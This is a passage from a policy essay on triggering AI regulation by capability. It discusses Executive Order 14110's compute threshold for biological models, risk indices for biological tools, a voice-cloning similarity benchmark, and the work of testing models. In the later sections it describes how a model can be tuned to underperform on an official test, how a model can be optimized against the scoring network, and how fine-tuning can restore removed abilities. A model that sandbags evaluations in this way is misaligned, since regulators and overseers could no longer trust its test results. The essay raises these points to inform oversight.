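Here N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P is the chance that an attack succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. A regulator would calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and multiply it by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

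The team worked through this calculation for cyberattacks using illustrative values, but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. The evidence on voice cloning is also too thin, because the FBI's figures don't show how many scams use a cloned voice or how often those scams succeed. For now, any capability threshold for voice-cloning models would be a matter of judgment.

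### The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110

The closest precedent for regulating specialized models comes from biological design tools, AI systems that help researchers predict or design proteins, genes and other biological molecules. Like voice cloners, many need only modest compute to develop, and most are free to download.

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data," meaning the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their development plans, security and efforts to find dangerous capabilities. This was a compute threshold for one field rather than a capability trigger, because a developer's duties did not depend on what the model could do.

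Few models came near the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one clearly above it, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B. It has 100 billion parameters and its developers trained it on a trillion tokens. Estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten. But xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and a Chinese company, and the US government would have had difficulty making them report.

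In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead later counted three models above the threshold by adding the protein model ESM3 and Galactica, a language model trained partly on biological data. Epoch AI thought Galactica probably fell outside the rule because most of its training data was not biological.

That exclusion drew one of the main criticisms of the threshold. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without those sequences making up most of its data. The developer would not have had to report such a model unless its training compute reached 10^26 FLOP, even if the model was better at biology than a specialized model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

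Halstead raised the more basic objection that biological tools do such different jobs that training compute may be a poor indicator of which are dangerous, though it predicts the abilities of chatbots fairly well. Regulators might then spend their time on a large, harmless model and miss a smaller one that deserved attention.

The threshold would have covered more models over time. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year, so successors to models just below the threshold could have crossed it within about a year. The government would have received more reports, but that would not have answered Halstead's objection.

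President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Stanford HAI stopped updating its tracker of the order's implementation. A month later, the developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, described it in a preprint and shared their code and training data (Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025)). According to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, training it took about twice as much compute as ESM3, and more than any earlier biological model. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters, which implies roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20 times the threshold the order had set.

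A later order from the Trump administration, on its Genesis Mission, instead plans a federal platform for AI-assisted science with strict rules on data and strong vetting of outside users. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted in December 2025 that the order does not refer to any new or existing regulations. The order's rules protect one government platform and would not affect a developer who publishes a biological model elsewhere.

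### Scoring biological tools

Halstead warned that the obvious alternative to counting compute, testing what a tool can do, could be dangerous in biology. Testing a chatbot mostly means checking whether it reveals things experts already know, while testing a design tool could mean producing new hazardous knowledge and then doing risky laboratory work to check it. Halstead suggested that governments instead list the abilities that worry them, search published research for evidence that existing tools have those abilities, and keep the results private.

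RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have since built a similar index, described in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The team found 1,131 tools, picked out 367 that might be among the most advanced, and assessed 57 of those. Each tool's score combined its potential for misuse with its maturity and availability.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed red, the highest level of concern, and another 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The red tools are 23% of those assessed, but the team chose advanced tools of many kinds, so the share among all biological tools could be much lower.

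The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that 61.5% of the most worrying tools (eight of 13) were fully open source. It also cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

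A red rating on the index, which assesses ability, has no legal effect. The executive order had imposed duties without testing ability. RAND is now building a successor to the index that will use software to screen new tools as they appear and include a calculator for developers to assess their own models. RAND says the calculator's result won't be a safety certificate.

Other proposals would attach consequences to the ratings. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework that combines risk levels with access tiers and checks on who is requesting access. Chan and colleagues want capability thresholds to carry proportionate responsibilities. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), an August 2026 RAND report recommends protecting some biological tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. Restricting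 these tools and datasets could slow useful research. All three proposals are still recommendations.

Biology also has a safeguard that synthetic media lacks, because someone with a hazardous design still needs physical DNA. Halstead wants the law to require DNA manufacturers to screen every order. A cloned voice can be used as soon as the audio file exists. However, anyone can test a voice cloner safely.

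### A pass mark for voice cloners

Clark and colleagues released a test that could serve as a starting point, ZTTS2-Eval, along with ZONOS3-Mini, their phone-sized voice cloner. The test has 74,041 utterances in two sets, one of clean read speech in 35 languages and one of everyday recordings in 20. The model is given a clip of a speaker and must generate the words of another clip in that voice. ReDimNet, a speaker-recognition network, then scores the result's similarity to the first clip, up to a maximum of 100.

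The test also scores pairs of real recordings of the same person. These pairs average 73.8, because people sound different from one recording to the next. A law could use that average as its threshold, so that duties would begin when a model's copies were as similar to the sample as another real recording of the speaker.

Nearly every open voice cloner in the comparison would be covered. Clark and colleagues gave eight models the sample recording and its transcript, and all eight scored between 75.3 and 83.1. Three of these models have 0.6 billion parameters or fewer, including OmniVoice, which shared the top score. Without a transcript, four of the eight runs fell below 73.8.

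Some models scored above the mark in one setting and below it in another. Qwen3-TTS 1.7B scored 78.4 with a transcript and 68.7 without one. ZONOS3-Mini scored 81.2 working from a speaker embedding and 69.8 working from the audio codes. A regulator would have to judge each model by its best setting, because a fraudster would use that one.

The choice of recordings matters even more:

| Recordings | Score of genuine pairs | Models at or above it, in their best setting |
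|---|---|---|
| Clean read speech | 70.7 | 12 of 13 |
| Everyday recordings | 79.3 | 0 of 13 |
| Average of all 55 language sets | 73.8 | 11 of 13 |

A law that used the clean recordings would cover almost every model, while one that used the everyday recordings, which are closer to what a scammer might find on social media, would cover none. Yet at least one model is good enough to worry about. CosyVoice 3 scored 85.3 on everyday Chinese recordings, above the 80.6 for genuine pairs. Its average was low because the test included many languages it doesn't support. A trigger should therefore apply if a model reaches the mark in any one language.

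A pass mark that nearly every model reaches adds little to a function rule. Lawmakers could cover the same models without any testing by writing "systems that imitate a person's voice" into the law. Raising the mark to 80 would narrow the group to VoxCPM2, OmniVoice and ZONOS3-Mini, but nothing in the data suggests that a model becomes a threat at that score.

### Why a high score doesn't prove deception

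ReDimNet measures how similar two recordings are in the features it uses to tell speakers apart. A clone can score well by copying the particular sample it was given, whereas a genuine second recording differs from the first in mood, wording and background. A clone that scores above 73.8 therefore doesn't necessarily sound more like the speaker than a genuine recording does.

The test measures intelligibility separately, so a model can score high on similarity despite obvious failures. Averaged across all languages, CosyVoice 3 got about half of the words wrong and still passed on similarity. A usable trigger would also need a limit on word errors.

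Developers can also train a model specifically to score higher. In the final stages of training ZONOS3-Mini, Clark and colleagues generated several versions of each sentence and favored those with few word errors and high similarity, as measured by ReDimNet, the same model used for scoring. The score rose from 79.8 to 81.2. ZONOS3-Mini had already passed before this training, so the effect was small here, but a developer who gave similarity more weight might raise the score further without making the voice any more convincing to people.

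The benchmark used no human listeners. To find out whether a clone deceives people, a regulator would have to play it to them, ideally over a phone line and mixed with real recordings. The pass mark could then be the point at which listeners accept clones of a speaker about as often as they accept the real person. This test would measure something closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent, but it would cost much more than an automated score.

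### Abilities that arrive after the test

A model can lack an ability when it is tested and acquire it later. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues gave an example in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (August 2026). They started with a model that generates video and sound from a written description. It could produce speech, but users couldn't choose whose voice it used, so it would have shown no voice-cloning ability in a test.

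The team took a ready-made speaker encoder from Qwen3-TTS, which turns a recording into a list of 1,024 numbers, e. They then added one new layer, W, that converts those numbers into two adjustments, γ and β, for the model's internal audio signals, h:

(γ, β) = W(e)

h' = h × (1 + γ) + β

Every number in the new layer starts at zero, so γ and β are also zero at first, h' equals h, and the layer changes nothing. The model gradually learns to use the adjustments during training. The layer has about 1.8 million weights, less than 0.04% of the 5 billion in the larger model.

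The team also placed a one- to four-second encoded sample of the speaker's voice before the audio being generated, so the model could refer back to it. They then fine-tuned the whole model for a comparatively short time, because the new layer alone would not have been enough.

They tested the result on 674 sentences from 30 English speakers. It had higher similarity scores than five existing voice cloners on all three recognition networks they used, but it got 5.8% of words wrong, compared with about 1% for most of the others. Human raters judged only sound generated without a reference voice, so there is again no evidence about whether listeners would believe the clones.

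The three scoring networks ranked the other cloners differently. IndexTTS2 beat both versions of Qwen3-TTS on two networks and was well behind on the third. A trigger that relied on a single network could therefore cover one model and exempt another for reasons that have little to do with the voices.

Kyutai had withheld its speaker encoder to prevent people from cloning voices, but Mikheev and colleagues show that a team that can retrain a model can make it work with another developer's speaker encoder. Smaller changes need even less work. Clark and colleagues controlled the emotion in ZONOS3-Mini's speech without further training, by adding fixed patterns to the model's internal signals as it generated audio.

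Biological models have the same weakness. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later recovered a modest part of the missing ability through fine-tuning.

One response is to make whoever adds an ability responsible for a new test, much as the EU's nudification ban treats someone who removes a model's safeguards. That would work for a laboratory that publishes its results, but not for an anonymous user. Another is to have testers try to add the ability themselves with a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The amount would have to be small, or almost any model that generates speech might fail.

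The case does show where a capability trigger could be more useful than a rule based on a product's description. A developer might present an audio-video generator as a filmmaking tool without mentioning that it can clone voices, but a test would reveal this.

### Who would run the tests

Puri considers capability testing a useful complement to compute thresholds but warns that it takes considerable expertise and that tests quickly go out of date. ZTTS2-Eval, for example, replaced a benchmark that the same company had introduced earlier in 2026. A regulator would also have to deal with thousands of small releases, many from hobbyists who don't respond to email.

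Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If the utterances in ZTTS2-Eval average ten seconds, a full run produces about 740,000 seconds of speech. At its top speed of 457 seconds of speech per second on one H100, ZONOS3-Mini would finish in under half an hour, and a model a hundred times slower would take about two days. Most of the work would be getting poorly documented models to run, finding their best settings and checking suspicious results.

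Puri also warns that dishonest developers could tune a model to do badly on the official test while keeping its harmful abilities. A voice cloner's developer could publish it with a weak default setting, or make it worse in a few languages to lower its average score. Testers could respond by trying several settings and using secret recordings. Commercial developers have some reason not to cheat, because they advertise high similarity scores to attract users. Someone who builds a cloner for fraud has no such reason and probably wouldn't submit it for testing.

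The most serious objection is that the law could harm people who need a good voice clone. Someone who is losing their speech to illness wants a synthetic voice that sounds as much like their own as possible, and may prefer to keep the recordings on their own computer. A high similarity score makes a model useful to this person, but it would also trigger the law. If the law then imposed a ban or a costly license, the best assistive tools would disappear first. Lighter duties, such as adding a watermark and publishing a separate version without cloning, would do much less damage.

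Testing could also fall on the sites that host models rather than on each developer. Puri's data on language models came from a Hugging Face leaderboard that had run the same tests on more than 5,000 of them, so a host can run automated tests on that scale. However, the leaderboard did not have to deal with developers who wanted a low score.

A host would still need a way to decide which models to test first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), like Heim and Koessler, suggests using compute as the initial filter. Voice cloning models use too little compute to be selected that way, but the host could use download counts instead. A threshold of 10,000 downloads would have selected Microsoft's VibeVoice 1.5B and Kyutai's Pocket TTS, which each had more than 30,000, but not the hobbyists' copies that had a few dozen or fewer. The host could match identical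 files by their hashes, so that the same duties would apply to a copy of a tested model as to the original.

The drawback is that users would already have downloaded the model 10,000 times before the test, and the host could not recall those copies. For models whose description mentions voice cloning, the host could instead test at upload, before publishing them. It could use the 10,000-download threshold for all other models, including audio-video generators that nobody has described as voice cloners. A developer who objected to the delay could publish on another site, so the arrangement would work best if the largest hosts, including ModelScope in China, adopted similar rules.
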